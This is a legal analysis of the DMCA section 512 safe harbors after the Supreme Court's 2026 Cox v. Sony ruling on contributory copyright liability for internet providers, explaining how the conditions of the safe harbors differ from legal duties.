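# DMCA safe harbors after Cox v. Sony: defenses, not duties

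## The safe harbors, the kinds of copyright liability and the Cox case

Section 512 of US copyright law limits internet companies' liability for copyright infringement by their customers and users. Congress added it in October 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and lawyers call its protections safe harbors. A company that meets a safe harbor's conditions owes no damages for the infringement it covers, and courts can issue only a few kinds of order against the company. The law was a compromise between copyright owners and technology companies. According to *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the owners feared that easy digital copying would lead to mass infringement, while the companies feared that uncertainty about their liability would stifle innovation.

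The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026. Seven of the nine justices narrowed the circumstances in which a company is liable for its users' infringement. The other two agreed that Cox should win, but warned that internet providers would now have little reason to meet the safe harbors' conditions. Whether that warning was right depends on what a company without a safe harbor can still owe, which depends on the kind of liability a copyright owner can prove against it.

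### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

A copyright owner holds the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work. Anyone who does one of those things without permission infringes directly, even without knowing or intending it. A print shop that puts an artist's drawing on T-shirts without permission has infringed, even if the customer who ordered them said the drawing was free to use.

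The Copyright Act has no express rule about people who help an infringer or make money from one. Judges filled the gap with secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement that someone else committed. It requires a direct infringer and takes two forms, contributory and vicarious, though the line between them is not always clear.

Contributory liability falls on someone who helps or encourages the infringer. One example from the case law is an advertising agency that promotes works it knows are infringing. Until 2026, appeals courts usually applied the test from Gershwin Publishing Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management, a 1971 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. The Fourth Circuit still relied on it in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), which the Supreme Court later reversed. Under Gershwin, anyone who, "with knowledge of the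 infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes to" another's infringement is liable. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, shortens this to "knowledge plus material contribution". The test did not require the defendant to want the infringement to happen, so an agency that knew it was advertising infringing records was liable even if it would much rather have advertised legitimate ones.

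Vicarious liability falls on someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and who profits directly from the infringement, even if that person neither knows about it nor helps with it. The standard example, which the Fourth Circuit repeated in 2024, is a dance hall. The owner hires a band, the band plays songs without a license, and the music brings in paying customers. The owner controls the premises and earns more because of the infringement, so the owner is liable along with the band. A landlord whose tenant infringes copyrights in a rented house is not liable, because the landlord does not supervise the tenant and collects the same rent either way.

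It is harder to say how direct the profit must be. In a 1963 case, a department store took a percentage of every record that a concessionaire sold on its premises, bootleg or legitimate, so the link between its profit and the infringement was plain. In a 1996 case, the operator of a swap meet took no commission but charged for admission and parking. The court let the claim go forward because the counterfeit recordings were a "draw" for the customers who paid those charges. An internet provider collects a monthly fee from people who do many things online, some of them unlawful, and it is not obvious whether the provider is more like the swap meet operator or the landlord.

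Before Cox, the Supreme Court had decided only two cases on contributory liability under the present Copyright Act. In the first, from 1984, Sony was the defendant. Film and television companies sued it for selling the Betamax video recorder, which some buyers used to infringe. Sony won because the machine was capable of substantial lawful use, such as recording a program to watch later. In the second, Grokster (2005), the Court held that a jury could find two file-sharing companies liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for infringement. Lower courts read these decisions as settling only particular questions and kept applying Gershwin to the rest. In Cox, the majority limited contributory liability to the two situations those cases addressed: actively encouraging infringement, known as inducement, and providing a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial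 or commercially significant lawful use.

### What section 512 provides

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out four safe harbors in subsections (a) to (d), each covering a different activity of internet companies. Under each, a service provider that meets the conditions "shall not be liable for monetary relief" for copyright infringement "by reason of" the activity covered. Monetary relief includes damages, court costs and attorneys' fees.

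| Subsection | Protected activity | Example | Is removal after a notice a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Transmitting material, routing it or providing connections for it | A home broadband company | No |
| (b) | Caching: keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery | A network that holds copies of popular pages | Only if the original site has removed the material or a court has ordered its removal |
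| (c) | Storing material at a user's direction | A video-sharing site | Yes |
| (d) | Linking or referring users to material | A search engine | Yes, by removing or disabling the link |

A company that fits subsection (a) is an access provider, and one that fits subsection (c) is a host. Many companies are both. Under subsection (n), a court must judge each activity separately, by the criteria of the subsection that covers it, so a company can lose protection for hosting and keep it for providing access.

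The four subsections refer to "infringement of copyright" without qualification, so the safe harbors cover direct, contributory and vicarious liability, provided that the claim arises from the protected activity. The Supreme Court and the Congressional Research Service have both described the safe harbor more narrowly, as a defense to secondary liability. But subsection (a) expressly covers claims over the "intermediate and transient storage" of material in the course of transmission, and subsection (c) covers storage on a host's own system. Storing a file means making or keeping a copy of it, and a copyright owner could try to sue the provider for direct infringement on that basis. The Cox decision concerned only contributory liability, so the safe harbors can still protect providers against direct and vicarious claims.

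Subsection (j) lets judges issue some injunctions even against a company that qualifies for a safe harbor. They may order an access provider only to close the accounts of identified subscribers who are using the service to infringe, or to take reasonable steps to block a specific, identified online location outside the United States. They have more options against other kinds of provider, including an order to cut off access to infringing material at a particular site on the provider's own system.

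#### The conditions

To qualify for any of the four safe harbors, a provider must meet the conditions in subsection (i). It must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its customers about the policy. It must also accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools that copyright owners and service providers have developed together, by broad consensus, to identify or protect copyrighted works. Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", and Cox's legal problems began with those undefined terms.

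To qualify under subsection (a), an access provider must meet five further conditions, all of which require it to play a passive role. Somebody else must start the transmission, and an automatic process must carry it out without the provider choosing the material. The provider may not choose the recipients, alter the content, or keep copies available for longer than necessary for the transmission.

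The safe harbor for hosts has more conditions. A host must name an agent to receive complaints and register that agent with the Copyright Office. A copyright owner can then send the agent a signed, written notice, with contact details, that identifies the work and the material to be removed and gives enough information to find that material. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner. Under this procedure, called notice and takedown, the host keeps its safe harbor if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The user can answer with a counter-notice. A host that wants protection from the user's legal claims must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has gone to court by then.

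Even without a notice, a host must act expeditiously if it learns of infringing material or becomes aware of facts that make infringement apparent. It also may not receive a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, a condition that closely follows the test for vicarious liability.

Subsection (a) has no counterpart to these rules. An access provider stores nothing that it could take down, and it need not remove anything on notice to keep its safe harbor. The hundreds of thousands of notices that music companies sent to Cox therefore triggered no takedown condition. They mattered as evidence of which subscribers were repeat infringers and, under Gershwin, of what Cox knew.

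Two more provisions limit how a copyright owner can use these conditions. Under subsection (m), no safe harbor depends on a provider "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity", except to the extent that a standard technical measure involves it. A host can therefore wait for notices instead of searching its servers. Under subsection (l), a provider that fails to qualify for a safe harbor can still argue that its conduct was not infringing, or raise any other defense, and its failure to qualify "shall not bear adversely upon the consideration of" that defense.

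### How Cox lost the safe harbor

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million homes and businesses. Some of its subscribers traded music without permission using BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which each user downloads pieces of a file from many others while passing pieces on. Only the internet provider can match the IP addresses visible in these exchanges to customer accounts, so copyright owners sent their complaints to Cox.

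Cox handled infringement notices under a thirteen-step policy, which the Fourth Circuit described in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018). Cox took no action on the first notice about a subscriber and sent a warning email after each of the second through seventh. After the eighth and ninth, it limited the subscriber's access to a single web page with a warning, which the subscriber could clear with a click. After the tenth and eleventh, it suspended service until the subscriber called a technician, and after the twelfth, until the subscriber spoke to a more specialized technician. After the thirteenth, Cox suspended service again and, for the first time, considered terminating the account, but termination was never automatic. Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day, limited how many it would accept from any one sender, and reset the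 count every six months.

BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox in November 2014. Its agent, Rightscorp, had been sending Cox notices that included an offer to settle each claim for twenty or thirty dollars. Cox asked Rightscorp to remove the offers. When Rightscorp refused, Cox began deleting its messages unread, so it never saw any of the millions of notices Rightscorp sent on BMG's behalf.

Cox's main argument for the safe harbor was that a "repeat infringer", which the statute does not define, is someone whom a court has found liable more than once, and that BMG had not shown that Cox kept any such customer. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. In ordinary usage, an infringer is a person who infringes. Elsewhere in the statute, Congress distinguished between claimed infringement, actual infringement and infringement that a court has "ultimately determined", which suggests that it would have mentioned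 a court ruling here if it had meant to require one. The 1998 committee reports also referred to a "realistic threat" of losing access, and the threat would hardly be realistic if it applied only to people who had already lost lawsuits. Cox's own policy did not follow its definition, since it counted complaints rather than judgments.

But Cox lost the defense because of how it ran the policy. In 2009 the manager of the team that handled abuse complaints told his staff that they could reactivate customers after terminating them for infringement, and called this "an unwritten semi-policy". Another email read "DMCA = reactivate". Until September 2012 Cox reactivated every subscriber it had terminated for infringement. Then it stopped reactivating subscribers but also mostly stopped terminating them, and average terminations fell from 15.5 a month to less than one. Between September 2012 and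 the end of October 2014 it sent more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but terminated only 21 accounts, at least 17 of which belonged to customers who had not paid on time or had used too much bandwidth. In one case a manager decided not to terminate a customer who had already had a final warning, noting that "[t]his customer pays us over $400/month".

Cox argued that these emails did not prove that it knew of actual repeat infringement. The court held that BMG did not have to prove this, because the safe harbor is a defense that Cox had to establish. Cox could not point to cases in which it had followed a final warning with a termination. The court accepted that providers need flexibility in writing repeat infringer policies, but found that Cox had carried out its own so inconsistently that it was left "essentially with no policy".

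The same opinion also gave Cox a new trial. The jury had found Cox liable for contributory infringement and awarded BMG $25 million, but the trial judge had told the jurors that it was enough if Cox "should have known" of the infringement. That is a negligence standard, and the appeals court held that contributory liability requires actual knowledge or willful blindness, meaning a deliberate effort not to find out. Although Cox had no safe harbor, BMG still had to prove its claim again.

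### The billion-dollar verdict and the appeals

In 2018 Sony Music Entertainment and other record companies and music publishers brought a larger case, over infringement in 2013 and 2014. Cox had already lost the safe harbor for those years, so it had to defend itself without one. The companies had hired MarkMonitor to watch file-sharing networks, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. The Fourth Circuit noted that over that time Cox terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy, which forbids copyright infringement among other things, and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills.

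The first two numbers cannot be read as a ratio, because one subscriber could attract many notices. Cox also could not tell from a notice which person had infringed, since a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory can share a single address. Cox claimed in its brief that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified, and the Supreme Court reported that figure without adopting it. More internal emails weighed against the claim, including one that proposed another chance for a customer who would "likely fail again" and who paid $317.63 a month.

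The twelve-day trial took place in Alexandria, Virginia. The plaintiffs limited their case to subscribers who had three or more notices against them. In 2019, the jury found for the plaintiffs (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). It held Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of all 10,017 works, found the infringement willful, and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work.

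On February 20, 2024, the Fourth Circuit overturned part of that verdict but upheld the finding of contributory liability, applying the two elements of Gershwin. The trial judge had ruled before trial that MarkMonitor's notices established Cox's knowledge. Cox argued on appeal that a notice of past infringement does not prove that the same subscriber is substantially certain to infringe again. The court accepted that a jury could have weighed that question, but it upheld the ruling on knowledge partly because Cox had forfeited the argument by not raising it in the trial court.

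On material contribution, the judges compared the provider to someone who lends a friend a hammer, which is innocent unless the lender knows the friend will use it to break into a cash machine, when it becomes a crime. They considered it similarly culpable to supply internet service to a subscriber whom the provider knows to be infringing, even though nearly everyone uses the internet for lawful things. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the hammer is lent for one known use, while a household has hundreds of uses for its internet connection and closing the account ends all of them. Still, the judges fairly applied a test that required only knowledge and contribution.

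The court reversed the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat fee regardless of what subscribers did online, and so did not profit directly from their infringement. It therefore also set aside the damages award and ordered a new trial on damages. The jury had awarded a single sum for vicarious and contributory liability together, after instructions that allowed it to consider Cox's profits from the infringement, and the judges could not be confident that it would have awarded the same sum for contributory liability alone.

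Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Cox filed its petition on August 15, 2024, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, and challenged the ruling on contributory liability. The music companies sought to revive their vicarious liability claim. Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024) objected that the appeals court had required profit from the act of infringement itself, when profit from the operation in which it took place should be enough. The justices invited the federal government's views in November 2024 and received them the following May. On June 30, 2025, the Court agreed to hear Cox's petition and refused Sony's, which left in place the ruling that Cox was not vicariously liable. At oral argument on December 1, 2025, only contributory liability was still in dispute, and Cox had no safe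 harbor.

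## What the Supreme Court said about the safe harbors

The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) makes its argument about the safe harbors in eight sentences on the last of its ten pages. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, had already concluded that Cox was not liable. He turned to the safe harbors only to reject one last argument against that conclusion, so the eight sentences make little sense without the preceding holding.

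The majority held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Knowing that some customers are infringing and continuing to serve them is not enough. The holding therefore rules out the Gershwin test, which required only knowledge and a material contribution, although Thomas never mentioned Gershwin by name.

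### Where the two kinds of proof come from

Thomas began by noting that the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability. When Congress wants to make people liable for what others do, he wrote, it ordinarily does so expressly. The Court had still recognized some forms of secondary copyright liability, but the majority was "loath to expand such liability beyond those precedents", which it found covered inducement and tailoring.

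Tailoring comes from the Betamax case, Sony v. Universal (1984). The film studios claimed that Sony was liable for selling a machine that it should have known some buyers would use to infringe. They had no evidence that Sony had encouraged anyone to do so. Justice John Paul Stevens, in *Opinion of the Majority in Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios*, found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis, so he borrowed the staple article of commerce doctrine from patent law. Under that doctrine, someone who sells a part that buyers use to infringe a patent is not liable if the part also has substantial lawful uses. Without this rule, a patent owner could control the sale of ordinary goods that the patent does not cover.

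Stevens applied the same reasoning to copying equipment, which "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this standard because some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, did not object to people recording their programs to watch later, and because the Court held that such recording was fair use even when the owner did object.

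Inducement comes from Grokster (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software and made money by showing ads to its users. The appeals court had cleared them because the software had lawful uses. Justice David Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, said this misread the Betamax case, which only stops courts from presuming that a seller intends infringement because of what the product can do. Courts can still consider actual evidence of intent.

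There was plenty of evidence of intent in Grokster. Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Neither tried to filter out infringing files, and both could sell more advertising as more people used their software. StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Souter added that neither the missing filters nor the advertising revenue would have proved intent alone, but that they counted because they fitted the rest of the evidence.

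The Cox majority took its two-part scheme from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurrence in Grokster. She had listed both grounds of liability and pointed out that Congress had written both into patent law.

### Why Cox was not liable

The case against Cox failed on both grounds. The music companies had produced no evidence that Cox promoted or marketed its service for infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. The Fourth Circuit had not found otherwise on either point. It had relied on Cox's knowledge, so no part of the $1 billion verdict survived once the Supreme Court ruled that knowledge was not enough.

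Thomas also credited Cox with discouraging infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and closing accounts. These are the steps of the thirteen-step policy that Cox had carried out too inconsistently to keep its safe harbor. The two rulings are consistent because Cox had to show that it reasonably implemented a policy of terminating repeat infringers to keep the safe harbor, while the plaintiffs had to show that Cox intended its service for infringement to hold it contributorily liable. A careless provider can fail the first test without having that intent. Cox's embarrassing internal emails, which had badly hurt its case in the lower courts, appear in Thomas's opinion only in a summary of the parties' disagreements.

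As background, Thomas noted that Cox could match an infringement to a connection but not to a person. He did not rely on this limitation when he explained why Cox was not liable. Under the majority's rule, a provider that knew exactly which customer was infringing would still not be liable for that reason alone. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* makes a common mistake in saying that the majority found no intent partly because Cox could not identify the person.

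### The objection to "only"

Ochoa mainly objects to the word "only". The earlier cases established that inducement or tailoring is enough for contributory liability, but not that one of them is required. Ginsburg wrote that liability "may be predicated on" either ground and did not present her list as complete. She was writing for three justices, and, as Ochoa points out, the word "tailored" does not appear in her opinion. Souter, writing for the Court, had explained that the Betamax case was "never meant to foreclose rules of fault-based liability" found in the common law.

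Ochoa finds no argument in the majority opinion for closing the list. Thomas did not discuss what Congress intended, what policy required or what the appeals courts had been doing for fifty years. The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" certain acts, and a House committee explained in 1976 that the words "to authorize" were there to remove any doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. That makes it harder to argue that the statute does not address contributory liability. The majority opinion also does not mention the three-way split among the appeals courts over the scope of Grokster, which was described in the question before the Supreme Court when it took the case.

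Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* accepts the result but also complains about the neglected case law. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) go further, accusing the majority of mischaracterizing precedent and mangling "the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

The majority has a stronger case when it holds that knowledge is not enough for liability, though not because of the quotations it chose. Thomas took one from Kalem (1911), a case about an unlicensed film of the novel *Ben Hur*. The sentence he quoted describes earlier cases about liquor sellers, and the Court in Kalem held the film company liable because it had advertised the infringing use. Another quotation, from the Betamax case, concerns "constructive knowledge", meaning what a seller should have known about its customers in general, whereas Cox had received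 notices about particular accounts. In the third, from a footnote in Grokster, the Court wrote that a company cannot be held liable merely because it failed to prevent infringement. As the Fourth Circuit had noted, that sentence applies only "in the absence of other evidence of intent".

A better quotation was available in Grokster, where Souter also wrote that "mere knowledge of infringing potential or of actual infringing uses" would not make a distributor liable. Stevens had urged judges to be cautious about extending copyright where Congress has not given clear guidance. Together, these passages support much of what the majority did, though not the claim that the list is closed.

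Both cases were about products, however, and Ochoa also criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony had nothing more to do with a buyer after selling a recorder, whereas Cox supplied its subscribers every month and could stop. Cox may have known nothing about a subscriber at the start, but the dispute was about what it had to do once it learned more.

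The Betamax opinion gives this criticism some support. Stevens distinguished Sony's position from cases involving "an ongoing relationship" with the infringer, since Sony's only contact with its customers came "at the moment of sale". He explained in a footnote why he would not apply the test from trademark law, and added that Sony would have passed it anyway because it did not supply "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement", a claim Cox could hardly have made about its accounts.

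But Stevens also said the defendants in the ongoing-relationship cases were in a position to control how others used the copyrighted works. An internet provider can cut off a connection but cannot control what a subscriber does with it. The majority could have answered Ochoa's point this way. Thomas noted in his account of the facts that providers lack direct control, but he never connected this to his reasoning, so he never explained why a rule about one-time sales should govern a monthly service.

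### Justice Sotomayor's route to the same result

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that contributory liability requires intent and that Cox had neither induced infringement nor sold a service tailored to it, but she disagreed that the inquiry should stop there. Because Grokster had allowed for other common-law rules, she considered aiding and abetting, the rule that best matched the music companies' argument.

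She drew its requirements from two recent cases about other kinds of wrongdoing. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by hosting posts from ISIS and its followers. An aider must consciously take part in a wrongful act to help it succeed, and the platforms had given those accounts no special treatment. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew some dealers were selling unlawfully, but Mexico did not identify particular unlawful sales or show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible.

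A person can intend a result in this sense without wanting it. Sotomayor cited the Restatement of Torts, a widely used summary of the common law, under which a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having intended it. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that this person intentionally aided the shooting, even if they did not want anyone to be shot.

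She concluded that Cox did not know enough, because the notices identified a connection and not the person using it. She accepted that after three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to infringe over that connection again. But it would not know which member of the household was responsible, or whether it was a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about connections in university housing, hospitals and military bases, or about the smaller internet providers that bought its service and resold it to thousands of people. At most, the music companies had shown that Cox was indifferent to infringement, which does not establish intent.

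Sotomayor's analysis is weakest on the family home. If Cox knows that infringement over a connection is substantially certain, it is not obvious why it must also know which person in the house will infringe. She answers that aiding and abetting often requires knowing who the wrongdoer is, a point she took from the gun case. Under her approach, a provider could therefore be liable if an account has only one user, or if the provider learns who is infringing and continues the service anyway.

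Sotomayor and the majority differ greatly over a provider that encourages nobody to infringe but knows that a particular customer will infringe again. The majority would not hold that provider liable, which is why Sotomayor thought the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete for internet providers. Ronald Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, called the disagreement narrow and described Sotomayor as allowing liability for a provider that took affirmative steps to encourage infringement. But that would be inducement, which the majority also accepts as a basis for liability.

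Ochoa would have preferred her approach, which would have kept the common-law method of developing rules case by case while still making clear that losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged infringement.

### The eight sentences on the DMCA

Thomas used three of the eight sentences to set out Sony's argument. Sony said that a safe harbor for providers that terminate repeat infringers would have no effect if providers were not otherwise liable for serving known infringers. It concluded that Congress must have assumed in 1998 that they could be liable.

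Thomas began his reply, "Sony overreads the DMCA." He then observed that Sony did not claim that the DMCA expressly makes providers liable for serving known infringers, and added, "It does not." This is a little odd as a response, because Sony was relying on what Congress assumed, not on what it expressly enacted. The point matters to the majority because it started from the premise that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability by saying so. On that premise, an assumption behind a statute is weak support for liability.

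In the next sentence, the Court says that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability for such providers", the phrase that commentators quote most. A defense matters only if there is a claim, and a copyright owner must find that claim elsewhere, either in the Copyright Act's rules on direct infringement or in the case law on secondary liability.

Thomas based the last sentence on section 512(l), the rule that losing a safe harbor must not count against a provider's other defenses. Cox had no safe harbor and was arguing that it had done nothing to make it liable. Section 512(l) prevented the music companies from using the lost safe harbor against that argument, but it did not require a court to ignore the underlying facts. A copyright owner can still offer a provider's emails as evidence of intent, even if the provider lost its safe harbor partly because of them.

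Section 512(l) is the strongest part of the reply because it comes from Congress. Whatever legislators assumed about liability in 1998, they wrote a provision for companies that fail to qualify for a safe harbor and still deny wrongdoing. The provision would serve little purpose if failing to qualify were enough to make a company liable. Such companies can still be found liable, however, and section 512(l) does not indicate how broad contributory liability should be.

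Law firms have summarized the passage differently. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* stays close to the text, stating that the Court did not regard the safe harbors as relevant to the scope of contributory liability. Kirkland & Ellis similarly describes the safe harbor as a separate, additional defense. Batliner and Wilson (2026), in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means for Tech*, write more broadly that the provisions "cannot be read to impose affirmative obligations or liability".

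The words "affirmative obligations" are theirs, not the Court's. Thomas addressed only liability for serving known infringers, because Sony's argument concerned only that kind. He had no reason to decide whether anything else in section 512 imposes a duty.

### What the Court left open

The Court did not rule on vicarious liability, and its refusal to hear the music companies' petition on that subject does not mean the justices agree with the lower court's decision. It also did not rule on direct infringement, since nobody accused Cox itself of copying or distributing the music. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects that copyright disputes may now focus more on direct liability, which the new rule does not directly affect.

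Cox also asked whether knowing about someone else's infringement is enough to make a provider's infringement willful. Willfulness raises the maximum award to $150,000 a work. The Court accepted the question but did not answer it. Ochoa infers that knowledge would not be enough, because it no longer establishes contributory liability.

It is also unclear how much lawful use a service needs to avoid counting as tailored to infringement. In Grokster (2005), a statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. Ginsburg and two other justices thought the lower courts had been wrong to clear the software on such thin evidence of lawful use. Justice Stephen Breyer and two others thought about 10% was enough, especially as lawful uses were likely to grow. They noted that only about 9% of Betamax recordings had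 been of programs whose owners consented. The remaining justices declined to settle the question. The Cox majority used Ginsburg's wording but did not settle the question either, because internet access would pass any version of the test.

Finally, the Court did not consider who qualifies for a safe harbor. It noted in a footnote that Cox had lost the defense under the Fourth Circuit's 2018 decision in the BMG case. The Court rejected that decision's view of contributory liability but did not review its safe harbor ruling. The Fourth Circuit's reading of "repeat infringer" and its requirement that a provider actually carry out its policy therefore still apply to any company in that circuit that wants the defense.

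## How a condition differs from a duty

The requirements of the DMCA safe harbors are conditions of a defense, not duties, so a company that does not want the defense can ignore them. Similarly, a home insurance policy may cover burglary only if the house has a working alarm. A homeowner who never installs one breaks no law, and nobody can sue or fine them for it. The insurer can refuse to pay after a burglary, but if there is no burglary, the missing alarm has no consequence. By contrast, if the law requires a landlord to install smoke alarms, the landlord has a duty, and the city can fine them for not doing so even if the building never catches fire.

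Ending the accounts of repeat infringers is a condition of the safe harbor, not a duty. No copyright owner can sue a provider for lacking a repeat-infringer policy, and section 512 gives no government agency the power to fine the provider for it. The owner can sue only for infringement, and must prove either that the provider infringed directly or that it is secondarily liable for what a user did. The provider can raise the safe harbor as a defense, and must then prove that it met the conditions. If it did nothing to meet them, it loses that defense, but the owner still has to prove the claim.

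Courts decide whether a defendant is liable separately from whether it qualifies for the safe harbor. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Google, Inc.* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California called the safe harbor an "affirmative defense", which the defendant must prove, and noted that the appeals court had already examined Google's liability without considering it. In the BMG case, the Fourth Circuit denied Cox the safe harbor but still gave it a new trial on liability. If the repeat-infringer policy had been a duty, BMG could have sued Cox simply for failing to carry it out.

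### Four providers

Whether a provider meets the conditions and whether it would be liable without the safe harbor are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. The companies in this table are invented.

| Provider | Meets the conditions? | Liable without the safe harbor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video site that removes a user's pirated film after a notice, where a court would treat storing and showing the film as direct infringement | Yes | Yes | Owes no damages, thanks to the safe harbor |
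| A broadband company that closes repeat infringers' accounts and has never encouraged piracy | Yes | No | Owes no damages, and would owe none anyway |
| A file-sharing site that advertises pirated films and never closes an account | No | Yes | Owes damages for the infringement it induced |
| A broadband company that keeps known infringers online but has never encouraged piracy | No | No | Owes nothing |

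Only the video site benefits from the defense. The file-sharing site owes damages because it encouraged infringement. If its users had never infringed, it would owe nothing for failing to close accounts.

The last row describes Cox since March 2026. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, Cox would have been liable. The careful broadband company used to need the safe harbor in case it was sued for being slow to cut off a customer it knew was infringing, but it no longer faces that claim.

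A company has to choose its policies years before a court rules, so it can't yet know the answers that are assumed in the table. It may want the safe harbor as insurance, even if it turns out not to need it. The defense can also end a lawsuit without a fight over liability if the company can easily prove it met the conditions. Cox could not, and it spent years arguing about its policy before losing on that issue.

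### Which parts of section 512 impose duties

Some lawyers have applied the Court's remark about defenses to the whole statute. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a lawyer writing as jjtpesq accurately described the safe harbors as "defenses, not duties", but also called the DMCA "a shield rather than a source of affirmative duties". The law firm Harness IP, in *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), similarly writes that the Court held that the DMCA "does not itself impose new duties".

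Both go further than the Supreme Court, whose remark covered only internet providers that serve known infringers. The remark would be wrong as a description of the whole DMCA, because the DMCA also bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and that ban is not a defense. Even within section 512, some provisions are duties.

The clearest duty that section 512 places on providers is in subsection (h). A copyright owner can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering a provider to identify an alleged infringer. The owner files a copy of a takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that the information will be used only to protect rights under copyright law. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. Under the statute, the provider "shall expeditiously disclose" the information it has, "regardless of whether the service provider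 responds to the notification". A provider that refuses faces the usual penalties for disobeying a federal subpoena, including contempt of court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Service Providers Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* correctly says that subsection (h) "obligates service providers" to identify suspected infringers. But it also presents cooperation with copyright owners as something providers give in exchange for immunity. This is misleading about subpoenas, which providers must obey even if they have no immunity.

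The duty to identify customers may not apply to a company like Cox when it only provides internet access. A copyright owner's request must include a notice identifying material for the provider to remove or disable, and an access provider stores nothing it could remove. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument from Verizon, which had refused to identify customers accused of sharing music.

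Subsection (f) also creates a duty, though mainly for people other than providers. Anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that something is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, is liable for the resulting damage, including attorneys' fees. Suppose a shop owner reports a rival's advertisement as infringing, knowing that it is not, and a video site takes it down. The rival can sue the shop owner for lost sales, and the video site can sue for any losses of its own. If the site had ignored the notice, neither could sue under subsection (f), because the claim requires that the provider relied on the misrepresentation.

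Section 512 creates a new ground for suing, but the duty it creates falls on those who send notices and counter-notices. A provider is more likely to be the victim of a breach than to commit one.

The rule in subsection (g) about restoring material is a condition of immunity, though it reads like a duty. A host that removes something in good faith is immune from legal claims over the removal, including claims by the user who posted it. If the host acted on a takedown notice, it keeps that immunity only if it promptly tells the user about the removal, forwards any counter-notice to the person who complained, and follows the timetable for putting the material back. A host that never restores the material loses the immunity, but the user still needs a legal basis for suing it. The obvious one is breach of contract, but many websites' terms of service let them remove whatever they like.

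The restoration rule is the takedown rule in reverse, with the user in the copyright owner's place. The two rules could have conflicted, since putting a disputed video back might itself seem to infringe. Congress therefore provided that a host does not become liable for infringing the work by following the restoration procedure.

The "defenses only" reading is therefore right about the four safe harbors, all their conditions, and restoring material, but wrong about subpoenas and false notices. It still holds on the question Sony raised, whether a provider must pay for its users' infringement, because the subpoena provision only makes a provider hand over a name and the false-notice provision only punishes lying.

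### How the condition came to work like a duty

Before 2026, few providers could rely on the distinction. Keeping customers' accounts open after receiving infringement notices was not unlawful in itself, but it could still leave an internet provider owing damages. A provider that did this often enough had not reasonably implemented its policy on repeat infringers, so it lost the safe harbor. Under Gershwin, the notices also showed that it knew about the infringement, and its continued service was a material contribution. The copyright owner could then claim statutory damages, which are set within a range fixed by law and require no proof of loss.

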